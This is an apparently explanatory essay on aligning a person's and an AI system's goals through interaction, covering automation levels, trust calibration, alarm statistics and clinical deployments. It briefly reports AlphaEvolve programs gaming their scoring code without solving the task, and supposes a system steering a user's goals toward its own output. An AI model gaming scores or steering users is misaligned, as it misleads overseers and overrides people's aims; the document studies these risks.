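# Aligning the goals of a person and an AI system through interaction

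## What it means for a person and an AI system to share a goal

When a person and an AI system work together, goal alignment is the degree to which the system pursues what the person wants from the task, including after the person's aims or the situation change. A system can give correct answers and still be poorly aligned. Suppose a scheduling assistant manages a research director's calendar. It finds a slot for every request, never double-books, and allows for travel and time zones, but within a month it has filled every gap in the week, including the time the director had left open to think. No single booking is wrong, but together they serve a goal the director does not have. A more capable scheduler with the same goal would have filled the gaps sooner.

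Designers have long guarded against machine error with human-in-the-loop designs, in which a person must supply, check or approve something before the system's output takes effect. But the director could have approved each of those meetings and still lost the week to them. A newer school of thought holds that two-way interaction during the work can align the goals of the person and the system, because each can observe, direct and adapt to the other. Researchers in human-computer interaction, AI and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) disagree about whether it can, and about what its drawbacks are.

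### The basic terms

Psychologists define a goal as a mental representation of a desired future state. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) use that definition in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, where they argue that AI systems at work should keep an explicit record of what people are trying to achieve. Goal alignment can apply to an AI system even if it has no mental representations. Its goal is the outcome its actions tend towards, given its instructions, its training and whatever score it optimises. For the scheduling assistant, that outcome was a full calendar.

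Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct, and reliability is how consistently the system performs as expected over time and across conditions. An assistant that schedules 98 of 100 meetings correctly is accurate, but if its errors always fall in the week the clocks change, it is unreliable that week. Both measures compare the system with a standard that somebody chose beforehand, and neither establishes whether that standard was the person's own.

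*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the research by a US expert committee of the National Academies, quotes a definition of responsivity as the degree to which automation "effectively adapts to the person and situation". A responsive scheduling assistant might notice that a director has declined three Thursday-morning meetings in a row and ask whether to keep Thursdays free. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee distinguish responsivity from reliability, dependability and predictability, which they class as performance qualities. Their example is response time, since a fast answer can score well on performance and still interrupt someone at a bad moment.

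Interactivity is the capacity of a person and an AI system to affect each other's behaviour while they work. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) rejects this two-way definition as too restrictive and also counts one-way influence, such as an AI output swaying a clinician's judgement. *Socioduality* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which one party's response must become part of the conditions under which the other forms its next move. Only the stricter definition helps align goals. If a risk score sways a radiologist but nothing the radiologist then does reaches the system, the system cannot correct its course.

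A system can also have the channel without using it well. A chatbot that replies to every complaint by repeating the same mistake has plenty of interactivity but almost no responsivity. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* argues that interactivity "should scale alongside intelligence", and focuses on real-time exchange with models that take in audio, video and text continuously. Interactivity can also include slower exchanges, such as a week of emails.

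Joint performance is the result that a person and an AI system achieve together. Researchers call it complementarity when that result is better than what either achieves alone, and the National Academies committee considers a human-AI team effective only if it meets this standard.

Coordination means arranging the timing and order of actions that depend on each other. For example, the assistant should not book the venue before the director has approved the budget. Cooperation means giving up some individual benefit for a greater joint one when goals differ. The director cooperates by giving up a morning set aside for writing to see an urgent visitor. It is less obvious what a machine gives up, but a scheduling assistant that leaves a slot empty scores lower on its own measure, which is a similar sacrifice. Two parties with identical goals need only coordinate, but better timing will not help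 when their goals conflict.

### What to do, how to do it, how to check it

In older software, a person chooses a specific operation, such as deleting a word, and the machine performs it. With current AI, the person describes an outcome and the system works out how to achieve it. A mismatch can arise at different points in this process. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic cycle of input, work and output, and defines a kind of alignment for each step.

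Specification alignment takes place at the input stage and concerns what the system should do. Terry and colleagues use the running example of the request "Write a TODO app", which leaves out the programming language, the platform and the features. Before it starts, a coding assistant can state how it reads the request, for instance as an app in JavaScript and HTML in which users can add and delete items. The user confirms or corrects that reading, and the two repeat the exchange until the user is reasonably sure that the system has understood. Terry and colleagues distinguish this from the quality of the work. For example, an image generator may produce a flawless photograph that omits half of what the user asked for.

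The system doesn't always have to check its interpretation with the user before acting. If editing a finished draft is as quick as editing the request, the system may as well act and let the user react. Terry and colleagues want the user to see the interpretation beforehand when actions are costly, dangerous or irreversible. Sending forty calendar invitations to outside guests is probably one of those actions.

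Process alignment concerns how the system reaches the outcome. For the TODO app, it covers the libraries, the coding style, and who writes what, since a user who wants to learn programming may prefer to write part of the code. If the assistant delivered the finished app to that user, it would meet the specification but not the user's goal of learning. People need some view of a process to control it, but the machine's process may look nothing like a person's. Many image generators, for example, begin with random noise. One remedy is a simplified version of the process that people can edit, which Terry and colleagues call a surrogate process. They describe a spreadsheet tool that turns its generated code into plain-language steps, lets the user change the steps, and then regenerates the code.

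Evaluation alignment concerns the user's ability to verify that the output meets the objective and, more demandingly, to understand the output. Running the new app in a sandbox helps the user verify it, and comments in the code help the user understand it. A weak check can hide a mismatch at either of the earlier steps. If the scheduling assistant reports each week how many requests it placed, and the number keeps rising, the director has no reason to look further.

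In some systems, the specification and the check are nearly the same thing. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by generating and testing variants, takes from its user a problem statement, a starting program and a scoring function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes produced programs that raised the score without solving the mathematician's problem, for instance by returning a type of data that the scoring code was not written to handle.

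### Why goals come apart

This can happen without bad faith, often because the request leaves out too much. Someone who asks for a summary of a report may be preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or joining a new project, and each calls for a different summary. Molinaro and colleagues observe that the reason behind a request rarely reaches the system, whereas a human colleague could often infer it from shared experience. People cannot always supply the reason themselves. Molinaro and colleagues cite a study by Bond and others in which people often omitted objectives they later recognised as important. Goals also form a hierarchy. "Book the meeting" serves "keep the project moving", which serves "do good research". A request tends to name only the lowest goal, and the scheduling assistant achieved that one while damaging the highest.

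A difference in information has a similar effect. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that answers a teacher's correspondence. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The teacher values consistency and has refused such requests before. The assistant knows about those refusals but not the values behind them, so it sends a polite refusal that cites the teacher's rules. The teacher would have granted the extension, because in a case this severe they put care for the student above the rule.

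The National Academies committee warned that people may distrust an AI system that performs well, because it acts on broader information than they can see and its goals no longer match theirs. The committee also raised the problem of concept drift, in which current conditions differ from those the system was trained for.

Goals can also differ by role. The committee's military examples include squadron leaders who make decisions on the ground while the broader strategy changes above them, so a unit's local goal may conflict with the shared goal. In Chiou and Lee's preliminary criteria, a responsive machine puts the shared goal first (the commander's, say), even against the goals of the person working beside it. If the research institute wants every visitor seen and the director wants Thursdays free, an assistant built to that rule fills the Thursdays. The assistant is then misaligned with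 the director, although the institute would say it is doing its job.

The hardest cases are those where the goal changes during the work. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that collaborate with users, separates preferences that a shopper has but does not mention, such as a shoe size, from preferences that the conversation itself triggers. For example, a shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates might want a running shoe with one after the agent mentions it.

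*DiscoverLLM* (2026) formalises this. At turn *t* of a conversation, the user's intent is a set of requirements, *I_t*. A second set, *R(I_t)*, contains refinements that the user has not yet formed but could adopt if the conversation brought them up. The user can ask only for what is already in *I_t*. For example, someone who wants a poem with an animal in it might read a draft about a dog, realise that the animal should be a pet, and end up with a haiku about a tabby cat. Under this model, asking the user at the outset what they wanted could not have revealed the tabby cat, because they did not yet want one.

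Experts also discover and refine their objectives by working with an AI system. Bäuerle and colleagues coined the term "intentmaking" for this process in a study that followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months.

Goal alignment is hard to measure when a person's goal changes during the interaction. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) uses *G_0* for the target a user states at the start and *G_t* for the one the user implicitly endorses after a long interaction. It argues that *G_t* may depend on the path, because different but equally plausible sequences of AI proposals could lead the same user to different targets. A system that holds to *G_0* may deliver something the person no longer wants. Judging the system by *G_t* avoids that problem, but the system could then score well by moving the person towards whatever it was going to produce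 anyway.

### A term without a settled meaning

The National Academies committee wrote that effective teammates need aligned goals, but that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear." The committee had difficulty defining it because teammates with different jobs, such as a pilot and a navigator, need different goals. It settled on compatibility, meaning that members understand the overarching goal and hold individual goals that may differ but do not conflict. It also listed the mechanisms of goal alignment, at least for large and dispersed teams, as a research gap.

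Later work has only partly solved the problem. Lee (2024), in *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, found that most studies of clearer goals between people and automation were theoretical or anecdotal. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers in a field whose standard definitions require a common goal, and still had to ask what sharing a goal with an AI means and at what level of abstraction to look for it. *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration* (2026), which concerns software teams, states that existing criteria lack an operational metric and proposes measuring alignment from an agent's specifications, prompts and constraints. This method would detect a badly briefed agent early but miss later changes to the goal.

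Hegemann and colleagues use a 13-item questionnaire to ask users to what extent a system seems to understand and act on what matters to them. They call this perceived alignment, since users can judge only the behaviour they see.

### One person's task and human values in general

Most public discussion of "AI alignment" is about training models to respect human values. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, list six things an AI might align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed desires, interests, or values. They choose values, meaning that AI systems do what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it. Terry and colleagues consider only the narrower case of an end user trying to get a specific thing done.

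The two problems overlap, but solving one does not solve the other. A model with impeccable values could still have filled the director's calendar while trying to help, and a system could match a fraudster's goal exactly. Hegemann and colleagues treat goals as values applied in a particular situation, and add that an observer cannot always infer the value from the goal. The wider literature is often imprecise about the distinction. They cite a review of 94 papers on value alignment, of which 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences in place of them.

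### Four positions and three disputes

At the level of the task, researchers take four broad positions on how to keep the system's goal close to the person's. In supervisory control, the machine does the work while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. Engineers have divided this arrangement into levels of automation. In the relational view, which Chiou and Lee defend, designers treat the person and the system as a pair to be designed together, and rely on the system's responsivity. In goal inference, the system is not given the person's goal and must infer it from what the person says and does, as in the formal models called assistance games. In delegation, the person hands an AI agent the whole task and judges the result, with little contact in between.

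Views differ on whether responsivity adds anything to joint performance once a system is accurate and reliable. If it does not, the effort is better spent on improving machines and monitoring. Views also differ on who changes when interaction brings two goals together, since the AI may adapt to the person or the person may drift towards the AI. The last disagreement is about whether interaction is worth the time and attention it takes, which matters more as AI becomes able to finish long tasks alone. Each question to the user takes attention and delays the work, which favours letting the agent work alone, but an agent that spends a day on the wrong goal wastes that day's work.

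## The case for machines that report and people who decide

The oldest view of how much a person and a machine should interact is that they should interact little. The machine senses, calculates and reports, and a person decides what to do. Because the person makes the decisions, nobody has to work out how the machine could share the person's goal. Engineers developed this arrangement for aircraft, power plants and undersea vehicles, and it is still used wherever someone checks an AI system's output.

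### Who does what

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared the abilities of people and the machines of the day. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force precisely, doing routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, computing, and doing many things at once. Engineers still call this Fitts's list.

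The list suggests a simple rule of giving each task to whichever party does it better. Fitts and colleagues warned that they could not foresee what later machines would do. AI systems now recognise images, improvise and reason inductively, so following the rule would give them much of the work it once kept for people. There may still be good reason to leave the decision with a person, regardless of who is more skilled, since the work serves that person's goal.

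The 1951 report also described four roles that people might have in future air-traffic control. They might have no role, in a fully automatic system. They might monitor an automatic system and take over in emergencies, or perform certain critical functions while machines did the rest. Or they might keep primary control, with better equipment to gather and display data. A system that only gives outputs to a person is meant to leave that person in the last role. In practice, the person can become a monitor, watching the work instead of doing it.

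Fitts and colleagues thought people would monitor badly. They wrote that people become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep, during tasks with long periods of inactivity. Someone who has to take over in an emergency also needs to understand the traffic at that moment and shortly before it, and monitoring is one of the worst ways to keep a person that alert. They advised letting machines monitor people instead, for example with equipment that prevents a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The chairman of the committee behind the report noted in a foreword that not everyone would agree.

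The US Air Force now uses a system of the kind they had in mind. When a fighter is about to hit the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control from the pilot. The National Academies committee notes that the system is credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent.

### Levels and stages

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remote-controlled vehicles and arms that work in deep water. In the supervisory control of the time, the machine acted by itself only for short periods under restricted conditions, and the person could reprogram it or take over.

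An MIT prototype from the same years could take a nut off a bolt without having to infer the goal, because the operator's commands fully specified it. The operator guided a mechanical arm to the nut, recorded the position, and entered a series of commands to grip, turn and pull. If the arm met more than a set amount of resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go and turned it again. Once the nut came free, control returned to the operator, who could also interrupt at any time by pressing a button or pulling the control stick.

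Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for its ten levels of automation, which grade how much of a decision the computer takes over. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the computer acts on its own. At level 7 it always tells the person afterwards, at level 8 it does so only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

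Human-in-the-loop designs go no higher than level 5. A scheduling assistant that proposes meetings and waits for approval is at level 5, and one that books them and then notifies the user is at level 7. An alarm ranks close to a machine that does nothing because it proposes no action, even though it may collect and interpret thousands of readings a second.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses that problem by dividing a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. An alarm is highly automated in the first two stages and hardly at all in the others. A medical system that detects a disease and recommends a referral is also highly automated in the first two, but it only partly automates the third and leaves the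 fourth to the clinic.

People cope better with automation at some stages than at others. The National Academies committee reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that AI is most useful, and least likely to leave people out of touch with the task, when it helps them understand events, particularly by combining large and varied sets of data. AI that recommends decisions can also work if people can easily see the basis for its recommendations. AI that runs a whole function, from gathering the data to acting on it, carries the greatest risk. On this evidence, AI is safest when it only reports.

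### The benefits of a fixed division

A fixed division of labour makes a system easier to specify and test. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, sets out numbered requirements for automated systems and a table of automation levels. A buyer can use these to write into a contract what the machine will do, and an inspector can check that it does. Engineers can measure how often an alarm misses a fault before any operator sees the alarm, then test separately whether operators understand the display. A system that adapts to each user is harder to test because it may behave differently with the next user.

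Responsibility is also easier to trace. The log records what the machine reported and when, and what the person did next. If the report was wrong, the machine or its maker is at fault. If it was right and the person ignored it, the person has to explain why. This is fair only if the person had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. Someone who gets two seconds to approve each of a thousand outputs is only nominally responsible for them.

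The third benefit is trust calibration, or matching a person's trust in a system to what the system can do. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills had the opposite problem, disuse caused by distrust, when they rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

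A person's trust in a system can be right on average but wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See add two further measures. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If a navigation system's accuracy falls from 99% to 70% and the captain's trust hardly changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. For example, a captain might trust the autopilot in open water but watch it near the coast.

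In their model, people base trust on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. People also use one kind of information to infer another. A good record suggests a sound process, and a known purpose gives some idea of what the process is likely to be. Trust based on several kinds of information tends to be stable, but a single surprise can destroy trust based on only one.

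Trust then influences whether the person relies on the system, but other factors matter too. A pilot may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Trusting people are also not necessarily careless. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, against 19% for the others, when the automation's reliability was constant. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

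Designers can apply the model by publishing a system's error rates, explaining its method in terms an operator can follow, and stating the conditions it was built for. These steps are easier when the system does the same thing every time. Chiou and Lee have since argued that calibrated trust is not enough, but operators would still need it even with a responsive system.

### What a person receives from an alarm

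Suppose an alarm detects 95% of real events (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 90% of cases without one (its specificity). The event occurs in 1% of cases. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 contain the event, and the alarm detects 95 of them. It also goes off in 10% of the other 9,900 cases, or 990 times. The person therefore receives 1,085 alerts, of which 95, or about 9%, are right.

In general, if *p* is the share of cases with the event, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alerts that are right is:

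*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)) = 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.099) ≈ 0.088

Psychologists call this the positive predictive value. A more sensitive alarm would hardly improve it, since even a perfect detection rate would bring it only to 9.2%. Engineers would have to raise the specificity from 90% to about 99% to make half the alerts right. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings from a sensitive system will be false.

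When the alarm stays silent, by contrast, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. Its overall accuracy of about 90% is useless as a guide here, because an unplugged alarm would be right 99% of the time.

People soon notice how often an alarm is wrong. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 56 students fill orders in a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked the quality of the product. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were right, depending on the group, and the students practised with the system and saw its true figures beforehand. In the group where 10% were right, which is close to the example above, students acted on only about 16% of the alarms by the second half of the session. In the groups where half or fewer were right, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

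Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. The students could not check whether an alarm was true, and a wrong response counted against them as much as a missed fault. If nine alarms in ten are false, a person in that position makes the fewest errors by ignoring them all, and also gets more of the other work done. This strategy is rational when both errors count equally, but disastrous if a missed event is a fire. Another 16 of the 35 compromised by answering some alarms but not others, although they could not tell which were true.

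In the next experiment, 80 other students could look up data that showed whether an alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds away from their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of the alarms were true, students checked almost all of them and made the correct decision on 98%. When 90% were true, students often acted without checking, and only 87% of their decisions were correct.

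Checking takes time, however. In the groups with the less reliable alarms, students who could check filled about 61 orders on average, against 75 for students who could not. People went on checking even when a check took nearly twice as long, but extra work from another task did change how they responded. In the worked example, if each check takes ten minutes, finding the 95 real events means spending 165 hours on false alarms, time that a busy clinic or control room may not have.

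Lee and See's three kinds of information help here too. The person should know that about 9% of alerts are right, so that a run of false ones does not look like a breakdown. Knowing what the sensor measures helps the person recognise a typical false alarm. If the designers chose to accept many false alarms to miss few events, the person should know that, because it is a reason to check each alert even though most are wrong. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a stricter condition from earlier work: a person and an alarm may do better together than the person alone only when false alarms are relatively rare.

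### Why people stop watching

People ignore an alarm that is wrong too often, but they also stop paying attention to a task when its automation is almost always right. Human-factors researchers describe someone who has stopped paying attention as "out of the loop", meaning they no longer know enough about what is happening to step in.

Bainbridge identified the basic difficulty in 1983 and called it the ironies of automation. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, including the moments when the automation fails. The more advanced the automation, the more depends on the person at those moments. But somebody who rarely does the work by hand loses the skill for it, and has to take over just when the work is hardest. Fitts and colleagues had warned in 1951 that pilots who relied too much on an autopilot might lose their skill in manual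 control.

Onnasch and colleagues found in 2014 that more automation improved joint performance while everything worked, but also made people more dependent on it, so that performance could be worse when the automation failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In describing the automation conundrum in 2017, Endsley argued that greater reliability does not solve this problem, because the more reliable the automation is, and the more it does, the less likely the person in charge is to know what is going on and be able to take over.

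People use automation to free themselves for other work, but the National Academies committee points out that this work draws their attention away from the machine they are supposed to oversee. The committee therefore expects little from a clearer display alone, since people have to look at it before it can help.

All this weakens the promise that the goal stays with the person, which holds only while the person is paying attention. Suppose the research director approves the scheduling assistant's proposals for six months and finds nothing wrong. By the seventh month, the assistant has been so reliable that the director probably approves its proposals without reading them, so the check on its goal has lapsed even though the assistant is no less accurate. If the director's priorities change that month, the approvals no longer reflect them.

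Designers have tried to keep people involved by automating less. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared various levels of shared control. The National Academies committee later found that intermediate levels improve people's grasp of the situation, but generally not enough to overcome the problem. Another approach returns the task to the person at intervals. In the experiments the committee reviewed, periods of manual work reduced workload, kept people engaged and helped them retain their skills. Results tend to be better when the operator, rather than the system, chooses when to switch, but a very busy operator may have no time to choose.

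Recent medical studies have found similar effects with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. Bainbridge would have predicted this drop, but the study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of it.

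*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested whether doctors catch an AI system's errors. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had taken a course in using AI and were free to reject the advice.

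### The dispute over levels

Some researchers think the level schemes are part of the problem. The National Academies committee summarises their criticisms that the schemes lack a scientific basis, fix in advance who does what, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. When a computer takes over a step from a person, the person's remaining work changes too. Even Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

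Kaber and Endsley each replied in 2018. They argue that the levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning by showing the different ways a person and a machine can share control of a function. The levels also let researchers test systematically how automation affects workload, performance and people's awareness of the situation, and connect the results to theories of cognition. They add that a system can move between levels during the work, and that anyone who builds an automated system has to decide how much control to give it.

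The reply about fixed roles is convincing. Parasuraman and his colleagues had also acknowledged in 2000 that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so the charge that the schemes treat people as interchangeable parts is too strong. But Kaber conceded that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree, and want researchers to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real control rooms face. A level of automation describes how much control each party has at a given moment, but not how they should work together on the same step, which the National Academies committee lists as a gap in the research.

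### Two screening programmes

Google's AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, did well in tests but badly in clinics. It shows that a division of labour planned on paper can miss things that matter in practice. On stored photographs of the eye, the system matched specialists, with a sensitivity and specificity above 90%. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs and patients had often waited weeks for a specialist to read them.

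The system rejected 21% of the more than 1,800 photographs nurses submitted in the first months. Its developers had set a high standard for image quality to protect its accuracy, but most clinics had no room that staff could darken properly. Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a day off work and a long journey. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought were readable. Slow internet connections also delayed results, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

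None of this would have appeared in the accuracy figures. The developers did not want the system to diagnose from doubtful images, and the nurses wanted to screen patients without sending them on unnecessary trips. Both aims were reasonable, but the nurses had no way to tell the system that an image was good enough or that a patient could not travel. They could only take another photograph or follow the rule. The research team eventually changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed the rejected images first.

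MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, divided the work in much the same way and had a better result. It enrolled more than 105,000 women, and its final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. An AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the images, two read those with the highest scores, and radiologists decided which women to call back. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without AI. In the AI-supported group, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screenings, against 1.76 in the comparison group, so the new method was at least as safe. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Sweden already had standard images, trained readers and a routine for calling women back, so the AI system was added to work whose goal everyone had long agreed on.

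## The case for AI that adapts to the person and the situation

A fixed division of labour suited the Swedish screening trial, where one day's scans were much like the next day's. Other work changes by the hour, and people have to revise the plan as they go. *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations* (Li, 2023) describes a NASA activity planner from 2002 that produced an optimal plan for the day at the press of a button. The mission almost removed the optimising engine because its staff found the plans hard to modify and check, a problem that better optimisation would not have fixed.

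In 2021 Erin Chiou and John D. Lee proposed a relational view of trust in automation. Lee had also co-written the 2004 review of trust calibration with See. By 2021 machines could do more and organisations had fewer layers, so people increasingly worked alongside automated systems instead of supervising them. Chiou and John Lee argued that in such work, a system's responsivity and its ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than its reliability. Chiou has since worked on measuring responsivity with Jessica Lee, her co-author on *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*.

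### Why the pair is the smallest unit

Research on supervisory control tends to treat the operator as a processor of information with limited attention, whose mistakes can be remedied with better or better-timed information. Chiou and Jessica Lee accept that operators need good information, but point out that work requiring human judgement often involves uncertainty that no display can remove, and facts that only one party has. More information can even do harm. People with too many options tire of deciding, and may hand the work to an available machine and stop feeling responsible for it.

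The relational view therefore starts from the dyad, here one person and one machine. Measuring each separately and adding up the results would miss whatever depends on both. Chiou (2016), in *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, gives the example of interruptions. Studies in human-computer interaction mostly measure the effect on the person interrupted, such as lost time, errors and annoyance. By that measure, the best number of interruptions is close to zero. But people at work interrupt each other because one has information the other needs. If an AI system interrupts a doctor for a minute and spares a patient a second blood test, the interruption was probably worthwhile, but a study of the doctor alone would record only the lost time.

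A model of two parties also leaves out the influence of other people. *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), the chapter on trust in a National Academies committee's report, notes that trust depends partly on reputation and gossip. A nurse may distrust a system without having used it because of what colleagues say about it. The committee therefore wants research on teams of three to eight and on whole networks.

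### The four parts of an interaction

Suppose a charge nurse (the senior nurse on a shift) runs one hospital ward, and an AI system manages the staffing of another. The wards are busy at different times of day, and each has one nurse to spare in its quiet hours. The charge nurse and the AI system can each keep their spare nurse or lend them to the other ward.

Chiou and John Lee's framework, as Li explains it, divides an interaction like this into four parts. The decision situation consists of the choices open to each side, what each stands to gain or lose, and any competing goals. Semiotics covers the information that passes between them. If the AI turns down a request and adds that three patients will arrive at four o'clock, the charge nurse has more information than a bare refusal would give. The interaction sequence is the order and timing of decisions, which the two may make at the same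 moment, in turn, or whenever they like. If the AI always decides second, it can first see whether the charge nurse has lent. Strategy covers the actions that start and sustain cooperation, such as lending first and seeing how the other side responds.

The person and the AI also need common ground, the "mutual knowledge, beliefs, and assumptions" that let them act together. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, explain that some of it exists before the work starts and some develops during it, and that neither side can anticipate the other without it. If the charge nurse writes that the ward is "short tonight", the AI has to know whether that means one nurse fewer than planned or too few to be safe, and the charge nurse has to know which meaning the AI has assumed. Without common ground, an AI system may adapt to the wrong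 thing.

Some researchers doubt that machines can share enough understanding with people. Chiou discusses an argument by Groom and Nass that people may reject robots as teammates because robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. She answers that automation may not need a shared understanding with people if it can recognise the situations that call for trust and cooperation. That seems right for a choice as simple as lending or keeping a nurse, but it would not help much with interpreting "short tonight".

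### An accurate AI that keeps its nurse

Chiou and John Lee describe decision situations with small tables called situation structures, which list each party's choices and show how the outcome for each depends on what the other does. They took these tables from interdependence theory, which the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley introduced in 1959 to explain how people in a relationship affect each other's experiences.

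Chiou contrasts two of them. In the first, both parties want the same combinations of choices. For example, if the two wards have to hold their handover meetings at the same time, and neither minds whether that is seven o'clock or eight, they can agree on a time with a single message. The second is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a reason not to cooperate. Lending nurses can take this form. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the score of the charge nurse's ward for one shift, and the second is the score of the AI's ward.

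| | AI lends | AI keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge nurse lends** | 6, 6 (total 12) | 1, 8 (total 9) |
| **Charge nurse keeps** | 8, 1 (total 9) | 3, 3 (total 6) |

Two wards that lend each other nurses both have help at their busiest times. If neither lends, each struggles through its busy hours while a nurse stands idle next door. A ward that lends a nurse and gets none in return does worst.

Suppose the designers told the AI to maximise its own ward's score on each shift. If the charge nurse lends, the AI's ward gets 8 points by keeping and 6 by lending. If the charge nurse keeps, it gets 3 by keeping and 1 by lending. Keeping scores higher in both cases, so the AI always keeps, which makes it perfectly accurate and reliable by its designers' standard. But the charge nurse might lend on the first shift, get 1 point, and never lend again. The pair would then score 9 + (19 × 6) = 123 points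 over 20 shifts, compared with 240 if both had lent on every shift.

Neither better forecasts of patient numbers nor better calibrated trust would change this. Even a charge nurse who knows exactly what the AI will do is right to keep the nurse, so the pair ends up with 6 points a shift.

Reciprocity can get them to 12, even if the AI still cares only about its own ward, as long as it looks beyond the present shift. Suppose the charge nurse lends on the first shift and afterwards copies whatever the AI did last time, a strategy known as tit for tat. Let *d* be the chance that there will be another shift after the current one. An AI that always lends can expect 6/(1 − *d*) points in total. An AI that always keeps gets 8 points on the first shift and 3 on each later one, or 8 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*). Lending is better when

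6 > 8(1 − *d*) + 3*d*, which means *d* > 0.4.

So if the chance of another shift is above 40%, the AI's own ward does better when the AI lends.

The example shows that an accurate and reliable machine can still limit joint performance, because the score it maximises covers only part of the result. The designers could fix this without responsivity by scoring the AI on the total for both wards. It would then lend on every shift, whatever the charge nurse did. But a charge nurse who considered only their own ward could keep the nurse every time, taking 8 points and leaving the AI's ward with 1. An AI that responds to the charge nurse's choices is harder to exploit.

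The example also holds only if a point on one ward is worth as much as a point on the other and each side can see what the other did. It applies only where nobody has both the authority and the time to order the two wards to lend, since such an order would make trust unnecessary. The payoffs stay the same from shift to shift, but on a real ward there will be days when lending a nurse would endanger a patient, and the AI ought to refuse. Chiou acknowledges that real decisions seldom fit such a table, since they contain many smaller decisions and people's roles are less definite.

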